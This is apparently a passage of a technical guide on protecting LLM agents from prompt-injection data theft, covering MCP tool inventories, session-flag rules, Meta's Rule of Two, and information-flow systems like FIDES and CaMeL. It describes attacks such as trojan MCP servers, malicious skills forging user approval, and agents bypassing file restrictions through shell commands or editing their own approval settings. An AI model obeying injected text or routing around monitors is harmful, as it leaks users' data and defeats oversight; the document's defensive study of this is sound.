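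A correct label can also become outdated, because MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of how servers in the official MCP registry change between versions, notes reports of servers that changed their behaviour after gaining users' trust. The developer can store a fingerprint of the tool's version, description and schema with its label, and withhold the tool again if any of them changes. This won't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged description when the tool runs on someone else's server.

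### How common dangerous combinations are

Zhao and colleagues collected their 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers in public directories. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 of the tools could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. The researchers then had an agent call these tools and confirmed at least one of the three capabilities in 1,062, or 8.7% of all 12,230. Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool.

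| Confirmed capability | Tools |
|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 |
| Reads private data | 406 |
| Sends data out | 190 |
| All three | 2 |

Only two servers had all three capabilities. These counts are probably too low to rely on for an inventory. About 30% of the servers needed hard-to-obtain accounts with outside services, and others needed elaborate set-ups or didn't run reliably, so a tool without a confirmed capability isn't necessarily harmless. The definition of sending was also narrow. Only six of the 487 tools that bring in outside text were also counted as able to send data out, although any tool that fetches an address the model chooses can send data.

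The number of servers with all three capabilities also matters less than it seems, because users routinely combine servers in one session. Tools that bring in outside text were most common on social media servers, those that read private data were most common on development servers, and those that send data out were most common on email and messaging servers.

To test such combinations in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools, nine across several servers and one within a Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions in a page or email and ran each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor, with confirmation prompts turned off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that always failed had to send the data out by naming a music collection, a step that had little to do with the others.

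Whether the attack worked depended heavily on the model. On one chain tested with several models and programs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually leaked the data. An inventory shows which thefts are possible with a given set of tools, but it is little help in predicting how often they will happen.

Measurements from 2026 cover related questions but don't count three-way combinations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted MCP tools by function and found that 14.8% access the web, 7.1% access databases, 6.1% access files and 5.0% run terminal commands. Tools that run terminal commands may need a yes in every column.

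*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) searched the code of 15,452 servers for paths that carry a caller's input to a sensitive operation, or untrusted or sensitive data to a tool's output. It confirmed 118 such paths in 87 servers, about 0.6% of the total. This figure can't be compared with the 27.2% above because it covers only programming flaws, and a correctly written email tool can still carry out the last step of a theft.

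*MCPHunt* (2026) examined agents that use several servers together and found that, across five models, data crossed between servers against policy at rates between 11.5% and 41.3%. The way the data moved predicted these violations better than the choice of model did, which gives some support to starting with the tools.

### Tools that don't do what their makers claim

The labels so far rely on each tool doing what its description states. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) added fewer than 25 lines of code to an example weather server from MCP's documentation to make it steal data. The new code included a tool that posts data to an outside address and a prompt template that presents the user's bank balance as useful for weather advice. When Croce tried it with his own bank account connected, the agent read his balance through the bank's server and sent it out. Claude Desktop asked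 for confirmation at each step, but the requests looked like part of the service.

A careful inventory would have caught this attack. The extra tool appeared in the server's list and should have been marked as able to send data out, whatever its stated purpose. The template also needed a row in the inventory, because an outsider wrote it and it entered the model's context. The same applies to tool descriptions, which can contain hidden instructions.

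A tool's own code can also send data secretly. If `read_file` uploaded every document it opened, the agent's log would show only a permitted read. The deployer can prevent this by running the tool without network access, so that the system enforces the inventory's "no" for sending. The Model Context Protocol also recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Some tools need network access to work. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that extracts text from documents using an outside service. It carried a valid digital signature, which proves who published the code but not what the code does. The tool did its job, but it also kept data from earlier calls and added it to a later, permitted request. A salary sheet could reach a service that the company had approved only for invoices. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts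 the files and destinations a tool can use, blocked direct transfers to an unlisted host but missed this leak in every trial.

No label on the tool's calls would have revealed the leak, because the salary sheet wasn't part of the call that leaked it. Aun and colleagues instead run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data that its destination may see. The deployer's policy sets those permissions, so a dishonest publisher can't loosen them. They detected no unauthorised disclosures in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested allowed them in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs.

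## Writing the session rule

With the inventory, the program can look up what each call reads and whether it can send data. To judge a whole session, it also has to record what earlier calls have read. Two session flags are enough for a rule against data theft. The program sets U when the session takes in untrusted content and P when it takes in private data, and doesn't clear either flag until the session ends.

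### Three rules and four orders

A developer can block outbound calls once U is set (the U rule), once P is set (the P rule), or only once both are set (the both-flags rule). The table compares these rules on four orders of events. The last column shows the ordered rule, a tempting mistake that blocks outbound calls only if a private read came after untrusted content.

| Order of events | Possible theft? | U rule | P rule | Both-flags rule | Ordered rule |
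|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, send | Yes | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| P, U, send | Yes | Block | Block | Block | Allow |
| U, send | No | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| P, send | No | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |

Log A has the order P, send, and log B has the order U, P, send. The U rule is Fred Schneider's automaton with `fetch_page` in place of `FileRead`. It correctly allows log A and blocks log B, but it also blocks an email that summarises a public page (U, send). The P rule allows that email but wrongly blocks log A. Only the both-flags rule blocks both possible thefts (U, P, send and P, U, send) and allows both harmless orders (P, send and U, send).

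The ordered rule misses attacks in which the private read comes first, even though it describes log B exactly. If the user has the assistant check a clause in the contract terms and then look at the supplier's page, the terms are already in the context when the assistant reads the hidden text. The hidden text then needs only an instruction to send an email. Because no private read follows, the rule allows the email.

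The simpler rules still have advantages. Each depends on fewer labels, so if someone forgets to mark the salary folder as private, the U rule still stops a web page from getting the salaries out, whereas the both-flags rule doesn't. The U rule also keeps a hijacked assistant from sending phishing emails in the user's name, which requires no private data. The P rule covers leaks that involve no attacker, such as when a model puts the wrong figures in an email. A developer who trusts both columns of the inventory and cares mainly about theft should choose the both-flags rule.

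### Flags that are true from the start

A session can contain private data before its first tool call. In the Silent Egress experiment, the access key was in the context from the beginning. Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal personal details from its memories of past conversations, as Willison explains, so the agent didn't need to open a file. The user's request can also contain private data, for example if the user asks the assistant to get quotes from three suppliers and mentions the most the company would pay.

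In all these cases the program has to start with P set, which turns the both-flags rule into the U rule. If the user attaches a job applicant's CV, the program has to start with U set, and the rule becomes the P rule. An email assistant is the worst case, because its first `read_inbox` call sets both flags and the rule then blocks every reply.

### The rule as code

The program runs this check before every call:

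```
# when the session starts
U = context contains text an outsider could have written
P = context contains private data

# before each call
decide(call):
    label = inventory lookup for this tool and these arguments
    if there is no label: return BLOCK

    new_U = U or label.untrusted
    new_P = P or label.private

    if label.outbound and new_U and new_P:
        return BLOCK            # the tool does not run; flags unchanged

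    U = new_U
    P = new_P
    return ALLOW
```

Both flags start as false. The inventory marks `read_file` as a source of both private data and outsiders' text. With that label, the first call in log A would set both flags, and the program would block the user's own email to the supplier. The program therefore has to label `read_file` by folder before running the logs. The contract terms are in a folder that only staff can write to, so reading them sets only P.

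| Log and call | Outbound? | U | P | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `read_file` (contract terms) | No | False | True | Allow |
| A: `send_email` (terms, to the supplier) | Yes | False | True | Allow |
| B: `fetch_page` (supplier's page) | Yes | True | False | Allow |
| B: `read_file` (contract terms) | No | True | True | Allow |
| B: `send_email` (terms, to the supplier) | Yes | True | True | Block |

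The program returns different verdicts for the two identical `send_email` calls because U differs. In log B, the assistant can still give the user the summary, so the user loses nothing from the block.

The code sets the flags when it allows a call, whether or not the tool then succeeds, because a failed page request can return an error message that the attacker wrote. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, applies the same principle to permissions that the agent may use only a limited number of times. Its monitor deducts a use before the tool runs and never restores it, since an email may have gone out even if the tool reported a failure.

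### What the rule guarantees

The both-flags rule allows an outbound call only while at least one flag is still false. If U is false, no outsider has been able to put instructions into the session, and if P is false, the session contains nothing private to send. An injection therefore can't make the agent send private data out, however persuasive the text is and whichever model the agent uses. This guarantee depends on three assumptions.

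A session rule depends first on complete labels, including labels for channels that don't look like tools. For example, a developer who labels emails to the user's own address as harmless can miss a data leak. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send such emails without approval, and Willison described in May 2026 how they could contain external images. When the user opened an email, the images triggered requests to outside websites, and those requests could carry data. The agent's final answer can leak data in the same way if the chat window loads images.

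The monitor must also see every call. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examined coding agents including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, found that a limit on file paths applies only to the tool that implements it, so a shell command can reach the same files. Models find such routes by themselves. When Google's Antigravity refused to open files that a project had excluded, its model, Gemini, decided to print one with a shell command. If the monitor checks `read_file` but not the shell, P stays false when the agent reads the secret through the shell.

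Finally, any text from an outsider that passes into the next session must keep its label. The flags disappear when a session ends, but a note containing outsider text can remain in the agent's memory. If the next session loads that note as trusted text, U starts as false when it should be true.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a related guarantee for the U rule. The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent that performs the same task under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two possible values of the user's data apart, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart. A calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free can meet this definition, because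 sharing that information is its job. The same assistant fails to meet it if an injection makes it send a password reset code.

Dongol's fence theorem concerns a monitor that acts when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could call. Under this monitor, the agent is relatively secure for every task plan and for every model behaviour in which each injection makes a single call and the times of these calls are fixed in advance. The theorem assumes an attacker who sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing.

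The theorem covers only agents whose steps a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted. That excludes agents whose model chooses every call, such as the office assistant, so for them the argument from the two flags has to suffice.

Dongol's small test cases are still useful for deciding where a rule should take effect. In one, an agent reads an email, gives up its sending tool, then reads a secret. It can't send the secret, but before it gives up the tool, an injection in the email can make it send whatever was in its memory from the start. The both-flags rule leaves the same gap between the two reads, so P has to start as true if the context already contains anything private.

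Another test agent reads an email in each round and gets its sending tool back when the user makes the next request. It leaks, because the previous email is still in the context and the model can still obey it. The agent becomes secure if each round starts in a fresh session. For the same reason, a program must not clear U just because the user has typed a new message.

A proof of this kind can't show that a rule is practical. A monitor that refuses every call is also relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't make any calls either. A follow-up paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), modelled three published attacks on agents and found that withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read stopped all of them. In a banking task, it also stopped the agent from paying the genuine bill it had just read. A list of approved payees would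 allow that payment, but wouldn't stop an injection from making the agent pay an approved payee twice. In a model of a support desk that answers customers' emails, withdrawing the reply tool left the desk unable to serve any customers.

### Blocking the read instead of the send

In log B, the program could refuse `read_file` instead of `send_email`. P would then stay false, and the assistant could keep sending email. This suits a research session in which the assistant visits many pages and then writes to several people about them. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session also works this way. Refusing the read also keeps the secret out of the context, so it can't leak through an outbound channel that the inventory missed.

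Some tasks require reading both private data and a web page, but not sending anything. If the user asks whether the supplier's page agrees with the contract terms, the assistant has to read both and answer in the chat. A program that blocks the send allows this task, while one that blocks the private read doesn't. If the assistant reads the terms first, a program that prevents the two reads from being combined has to block the web page instead.

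Open Edison is an open-source gateway between agents and MCP servers, which its developers announced in *An MCP Gateway to block the lethal trifecta* (76SlashDolphin, 2025). It sorts tools by the three ingredients of the trifecta. When a session is about to combine all three, the gateway blocks whichever step would complete the combination and has the model show a warning, so that the user can review the session in a web dashboard.

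A read can also return data without the private parts. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a boundary between the agent and its tools that filters out forbidden records and removes redacted values before the result reaches the model. If the user needs only the delivery dates from a contract, the program can return those, withhold the prices and leave P false. This works only if someone has correctly decided which fields are private.

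### Calls that read and send at once

The code adds a call's own effects to the flags before deciding whether to allow it. Suppose U is set, P is not, and the agent calls `send_email` with the contract terms as an attachment, named by file name. The mail program opens and sends the document without the text ever passing through the model. If the code checked only the old flags, it would find P false and allow the theft. The inventory's question about whether a tool returns private data also misses this case, so the developer must also mark calls that read private data and send it directly. Shivakumar and colleagues' rules about a session's history also include the call under consideration.

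For `fetch_page`, the same precaution is too strict. If P is set and U is not, the code blocks the first web page because fetching it would set U. But the request leaves before the page arrives, so the page can't have influenced it. In a session that starts with P set, the assistant could never open a page. The developer can fix this by recording, for each tool, whether its untrusted content arrives before or after it sends data. The code would then let the assistant fetch one page and block the next.

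To allow more pages, the program has to check who wrote the address. If the user typed it, the request carries no data chosen by the model, so the program can label the request as not outbound. The program still labels requests as outbound when the model composed the address.

### Calls made in parallel

Many models can request several calls in one step, and the program running the agent may run them all at once, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes. Suppose U is set and the model requests `read_file` and `send_email` together. If the monitor checks `send_email` first, P is still false, so both calls go through. If it checks `read_file` first, it blocks the email.

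If a model requests a file read and an email in the same step, the email's text can't contain the file, because the model wrote both requests before seeing any result. But calls can pass data to each other directly, for example when one copies the contract terms to a file and another uploads that file. The safest method is to combine the effects of all the calls in the step before judging any of them, so that their order doesn't matter.

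Running checks in parallel can also corrupt the monitor's own records. Two simultaneous checks may both find the flags false. One then saves the record with U set, the other saves it with P set, and whichever finishes last erases the other's change. This is a realistic mistake, since *Ring-0 by Default* found that parallel calls in coding agents write to shared files without locks, so updates can be lost. Both Dongol's theorem and the proofs for *Agenra* assume that the monitor decides one call at a time. A developer who runs calls in parallel needs to queue them for the monitor and update the flags before passing a result to the model.

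### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, is the best-known rule of this kind. It names three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context window, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta illustrates the three permitted pairs with an email assistant and three other agents.

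| Permitted pair | Limits on the email assistant | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads email only from trusted senders | An internal coding agent that filters its data by author |
| A and C | Has no access to sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | A web research agent in a browser with no saved logins |
| A and B | Emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | A travel agent that asks before it books or pays |

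A is close to U, and B is close to P. C is broader than an outbound call because it also includes changes such as deleting a file. Willison objects that an agent with A and C can still do harm even without private data.

Fixed configurations differ from the flags mainly in timing, since they depend on what the agent can do, while the flags record what it has done so far. Log A needs B and C, and summarising the supplier's page while consulting private files needs A and B. With fixed configurations, the company would need two assistants, or one that starts each session in the right configuration. With flags, one assistant can do both jobs, as long as they are in separate sessions.

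Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it can start with A and C to use the internet, then make a one-way switch to A and B that disables communication and gives it access to internal systems. The both-flags rule makes this switch automatically, because the first private read after a web page sets P and blocks everything outbound from then on. Meta doesn't detail how to make such transitions safely, but advises developers to break the path from A to B to C. Developers who read that path as a fixed order would write the ordered rule and miss thefts in which the private data comes first.

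The research agent can easily acquire B through the user's prompt. Meta limits the agent's access to private information "beyond the initial prompt" and has the developer tell users how their data might be shared. But if the prompt itself is private, the agent has all three properties, and a hostile page could make it leak the prompt.

### Permissions that shrink during a session

Several designs from 2026 keep more detailed records than two flags. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) replaces P with a four-level scale, from public to restricted. (This is Chris Schneider, not the Fred Schneider of the automaton.) The session takes the level of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, so its level never falls. Data can also carry a ban on leaving the organisation, and once the agent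 has read such data, the ban applies to the whole session. In the paper's example, an agent looks up salaries and later tries to upload a file to the cloud. The system blocks the upload and ends the session.

This is a P rule, since it doesn't depend on whether an outsider's text has entered the session. It works without labels for untrusted content, but it would block log A if the contract terms carried the ban. The system also rejects some sets of tools before a session begins. With 16 tool policies, its default mode rejected 79.2% of the possible pairs, and the email policy clashed with every other policy. A looser mode rejected 42.5%. These figures don't measure how many useful tasks the system would stop, but an office assistant that can't combine email with any other tool could do little useful work.

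Other designs do something milder than ending the session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that existing policy engines suit agents poorly because they judge each request without memory and can only allow or deny it. Tallam adds six outcomes, including modifying a call's arguments and narrowing what the agent may do next. The core of Tallam's engine took less than ten microseconds per decision when measured, so remembering the session need not slow the agent noticeably. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives coding agents temporary permissions, each for one tool, one resource and one phase of the work. When a phase ends, its permissions disappear from the tools the model sees, and the system rejects attempts to reuse them.

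An agent may respond to a block by trying a different tool. *ClawSentry* (2026) therefore records the effects it has denied during a session and checks whether each new call would have one of them. If the check is inconclusive, it sends the call for stricter review.

Any design that narrows permissions also has to specify who can widen them. In *ClawSentry*, an optional profile records what a session needs, and only the operator's channels can grant permissions, so text that an attacker influences can't grant them. *Trident* (2026) uses finite automata, as Fred Schneider did, with conditions on each call's arguments. An administrator writes a broad policy in advance, which might, for example, let the agent pay up to $5,000 to a supplier on file. A language model then derives a narrower policy from the user's request. The agent needs approval to go beyond the narrower policy, and it can't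 go beyond the administrator's policy even with approval.

More detailed rules are harder to edit safely. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task that may delete object A once and object B once. The monitor searches its permissions in order, finding one for B and then one for A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can then delete A again but not B. Their tool checks such edits in advance. In a test with 51 edits, it approved all 21 that kept existing work possible and none of the 30 that didn't. Changing labels under the both-flags rule can also have unexpected effects. Suppose P is set and someone removes the outbound label from `fetch_page`. A web page that the monitor used to block now loads and sets U, so the monitor blocks a later email that it used to allow.

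### Switches in products

The most widely available product feature of this kind is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which first appeared in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off features that connect to outside systems, including Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads.

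Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions whatever the session has read, like a both-flags rule with both flags set from the start. This makes it simple and strict. A user who only wants to research public information loses live browsing, even though there may be nothing private to steal. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data and considers it unnecessary for most users.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that, even with the mode on, data may still leave through enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features. In company-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which actions are safe. The mode also doesn't remove network access from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

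Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat and back on again. Turning it off is safest in a new chat. If a chat has already read a hostile file and private data, turning the mode off restores the outbound channel while the file's instructions are still in the context. Dongol's looping agent leaked data for the same reason.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, instead has a standing restriction that by default limits its web traffic to a list of approved domains. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor found that the list included Anthropic's own API. An injected instruction could supply the attacker's API key and have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. A session rule that exempted approved domains from the outbound label would also have missed this attack.

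### Why the rule has to be outside the model

A developer could instead describe the rule in the system prompt and ask the model to follow it. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*. Skills are sets of instructions that an agent reads to carry out particular kinds of task, and anyone can publish them. In the attack, one malicious skill has the agent write a progress note that mixes real progress with a false claim, for example that the user has approved deleting a source file. A later skill tells the agent to act on the note. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 97 of 115 attempts (84.3%).

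The defence used a program that marked as untrusted every file that changed while the agent was using a skill, and a prompt instructing the model to check those files against the user's original request before acting on them. The attack still succeeded in 68 of 115 attempts (59.1%). For attacks that deleted a file, the success rate fell only from 84.0% to 76.0%.

The prompt also made the agent much worse at ordinary work. On 72 harmless tasks with no malicious skills, the agent's work passed 56.3% of automatic checks, down from 86.7%. Dong and colleagues hadn't adapted the attacks to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better. The program's marks were reliable, but the model decided what to do about them, and no separate check ran before the tool that deleted files.

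They also show why more careful reading of the note wouldn't help. Suppose a decision rule reads only the note and its immediate context. Call the probability that it allows a forbidden action FA, and the probability that it refuses a permitted one FD. Then

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how different the notes look in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the attacker makes the notes identical, the two error rates add up to at least 1. The rule can avoid one error only by always making the other, just as a per-call check has to treat logs A and B alike. The missing information is in the user's original request.

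A both-flags rule would have stopped part of this attack. If the program labelled outside skills as untrusted, reading one would set U, opening the user's files would set P, and the monitor would block any attempt to send those files out. It would also block other network requests from then on, including legitimate ones. The deletions would still go through, because deleting a file isn't an outbound call.

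Moving the rule into code achieves little if the agent can edit the code's settings. GitHub Copilot's agent mode used to require the user's approval to run commands but not to write files in the project. One of those files contained a setting that turned off the approval requirement. Dongol recounts in the follow-up paper that a comment hidden in source code could make the agent change this setting and then run a command. The editor now requires the user's approval before the agent changes such files. The flags, the inventory and the monitor's code all need the same protection.

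*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) tested a system that keeps its policy and session records outside the agents. Across 200 cases, the system blocked 96.08% of attacks and wrongly blocked 6.38% of harmless cases. The largest improvements came where a violation depended on the session's history and not on the current action alone. The tests differ too much from those of Dong and colleagues for a direct comparison.

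Some newer results are more favourable to checks that use judgement instead of fixed rules. Claude Code's auto mode decides on permission requests for the user, and Anthropic made it the default on most plans in August 2026. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to install a malicious package in order to run the project's tests. A both-flags rule would block that installation if the agent had already read private data in the session and the monitor treated installing packages as outbound.

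## Tracking individual values instead of the whole session

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to compare the supplier's page with the contract terms, and then to email a colleague that lunch is at one. Both session flags are now set, so the both-flags rule blocks the email, even though it contains nothing from the page or the terms. This happens because a flag records only that something entered the session, not where it went afterwards.

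Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data and follows that label from where the data enters to where it leaves. The lunch email would then carry only the label of the user's request, and the program could send it. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so this works only if the program keeps some data away from the model that chooses the calls.

### How labels combine

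*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) labels each value as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. When the program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value is untrusted, and private if either is private.

| First value | Second value | Label of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| User's request (trusted, public) | Supplier's page (untrusted, public) | Untrusted, public |
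| User's request (trusted, public) | Contract terms (trusted, private) | Trusted, private |
| Supplier's page (untrusted, public) | Contract terms (trusted, private) | Untrusted, private |

These labels form a lattice. They are ordered from less to more restrictive, and any two have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. "Trusted, public" is at the bottom and "untrusted, private" is at the top. The labels of the page and the contract terms are between them, and neither is stricter than the other, so their join is the top label.

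Each of the four labels corresponds to one setting of U and P. A session rule with two flags is therefore information-flow control in which the whole session has a single label, and that label can only become stricter.

The program can also label a value with a list of permitted readers instead of "private". If Ana, Ben and the supplier may read the contract terms, and Ana, Ben and Carla may read a sheet of profit margins, only Ana and Ben may read a document that draws on both. The program can then allow an email if every recipient is on the list. A list of possible writers must instead include everyone who could have written either source, since any of them could have influenced the result.

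### Label creep

In ordinary code, a program can track which values go into a result. A model's output doesn't show which parts of the prompt it depends on, so the safe assumption is that it depends on all of them. Once the supplier's page is in the context, the program has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, including the lunch email, just as it would with a flag on the whole session.

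This is label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block harmless work too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", where every piece of data has every label and tracking them is pointless. Labelling parts of the context separately doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the model still processes them together. Dividing the work among several agents helps somewhat, but no arrangement of agents fully prevented label creep in the simulations in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026).

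### What a monitor can't learn from one run

Better labels reduce the number of harmless emails the program blocks, but they can't reduce it to zero without letting some leaks through. Fred Schneider explained why in the paper that introduced the "No Send after FileRead" automaton. Whether information flows from a secret to a message depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor can check only the run that took place.

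Suppose a private file records whether a company will renew its contract with a supplier. Two assistants each read the file and then email the supplier about a meeting.

| | File says "renew" | File says "don't renew" |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | "See you on Tuesday" | "See you on Tuesday" |
| Second assistant | "See you on Tuesday" | "Tuesday is cancelled" |

The first assistant's email reveals nothing about the file, while the second assistant's email reveals the company's decision. But if the file says "renew", both assistants make the same calls with the same arguments, so a monitor has to allow both emails or block both. Remembering earlier calls separated log A from log B, but it doesn't help here, because the assistants differ only in what they would have done if the file had said something else.

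A monitor that stops every such leak must therefore enforce a stricter rule than "no private information flows out", and the stricter rule also forbids some harmless emails. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program's code, since the code describes every possible run, but there is no such code for how a language model arrives at its output.

Costa and colleagues considered enforcing the full property, known as non-interference, but rejected it as too restrictive. They think it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible call after any private read, as the P rule does. Their system instead enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying private data into a public call. An observer may still learn something about that data from which calls the agent makes and in what order.

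### FIDES hides untrusted values from the planning model

The system built by Costa and colleagues, FIDES, reduces label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the planning model, the one that chooses tool calls. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result, with a label on each field.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the context's label, the program stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible.
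3. The planning model can use the name as an argument in a later call. The program substitutes the contents just before the tool runs, and they keep their label.
4. To process hidden text, the planning model can send it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable and inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
5. If the planning model has to read a variable itself, it can call `inspect`. Its context then takes on the variable's label.
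6. Before each call, the program checks the label of the context in which the model chose the call, along with the labels of the arguments.

In log B, `fetch_page` returns the supplier's page, but the planning model receives only a variable name such as `#fetch_page_0`. It calls the quarantined model to summarise that variable and passes the result to the user. The hidden instructions reach the quarantined model and can spoil the summary, but that model can't open a file or send an email. The instructions never enter the planning model's context, so they don't prompt it to call `read_file` or `send_email`. That context is still trusted, so if the user then asks for the lunch email, it goes out.

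If the planning model mistakenly inspected the page, it would read the instructions and might try to send the contract terms. Whether the call went through would depend on the policy. Costa and colleagues describe two checks for calls that send data. One requires that the model chose the call in a trusted context, and the other requires that every recipient be allowed to read the data. A developer can require either check or both.

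| Run | Supplier is a permitted reader? | Trusted context? | Either check is enough | Both checks required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log A | No | Yes | Allow | Block |
| Log B, after `inspect` | No | No | Block | Block |
| Log A | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Log B, after `inspect` | Yes | No | Allow | Block |

A developer who leaves the supplier off the list should accept either check, and one who puts the supplier on the list should require both. These combinations allow log A and block log B. Each of the other two combinations handles one of the logs incorrectly.

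The checks can also differ between arguments of the same call. For example, the program can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body. The assistant can then email a colleague a summary of the supplier's page, whereas the U rule would block that email.

### CaMeL writes the program before reading anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further and has the planning model write out all the steps in advance. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his own proposal from 2023, the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between a privileged model with tools and a quarantined model without them. In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. For log B, the program would be roughly this:

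```
page = fetch_page(supplier_page)
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise this page", page)
show_user(summary)
```

The program contains no `read_file` or `send_email` call, and the page can't add one because the model finished writing the program before the page was fetched. CaMeL therefore stops the attack in log B without checking a label.

Labels matter when the program already contains a call that an attacker could use. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the contract terms to the contact address on the supplier's page:

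```
page = fetch_page(supplier_page)
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find the contact address", page)
terms = read_file(contract_terms)
send_email(recipient=address, body=terms)
```

Hidden text on the page could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and in the dual-LLM pattern the email would then go to the attacker. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in his design. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records the variables each variable came from. Since `address` came from `page`, it is untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted recipient then blocks the email or asks the user, unless the address is already known.

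CaMeL needs more preparation than FIDES. Its privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the developer must therefore document the format of every tool's output, which it describes as a modest, one-time job. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. This worries Willison more, because he still finds security policies hard to think through after two decades in the field.

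### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It also plants injections in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-4o in 2025. The table shows how many injections succeeded and what share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

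| Agent | Label checks | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, one label for its context | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row is close to a session flag, so comparing it with the last row roughly shows how much tracking individual values helps. FIDES completed 15 to 28 percentage points more of the tasks in three settings, but 32 points fewer in travel. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as nothing private leaks, so the single label didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed there, while GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model,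 FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

As with a session rule, the zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer doesn't know which fields future attacks will use and would have to mark more of them, which would block more tasks. The zeros also exclude three cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues judged that cases of these kinds weren't real breaches, for example because the policy had blocked the call.

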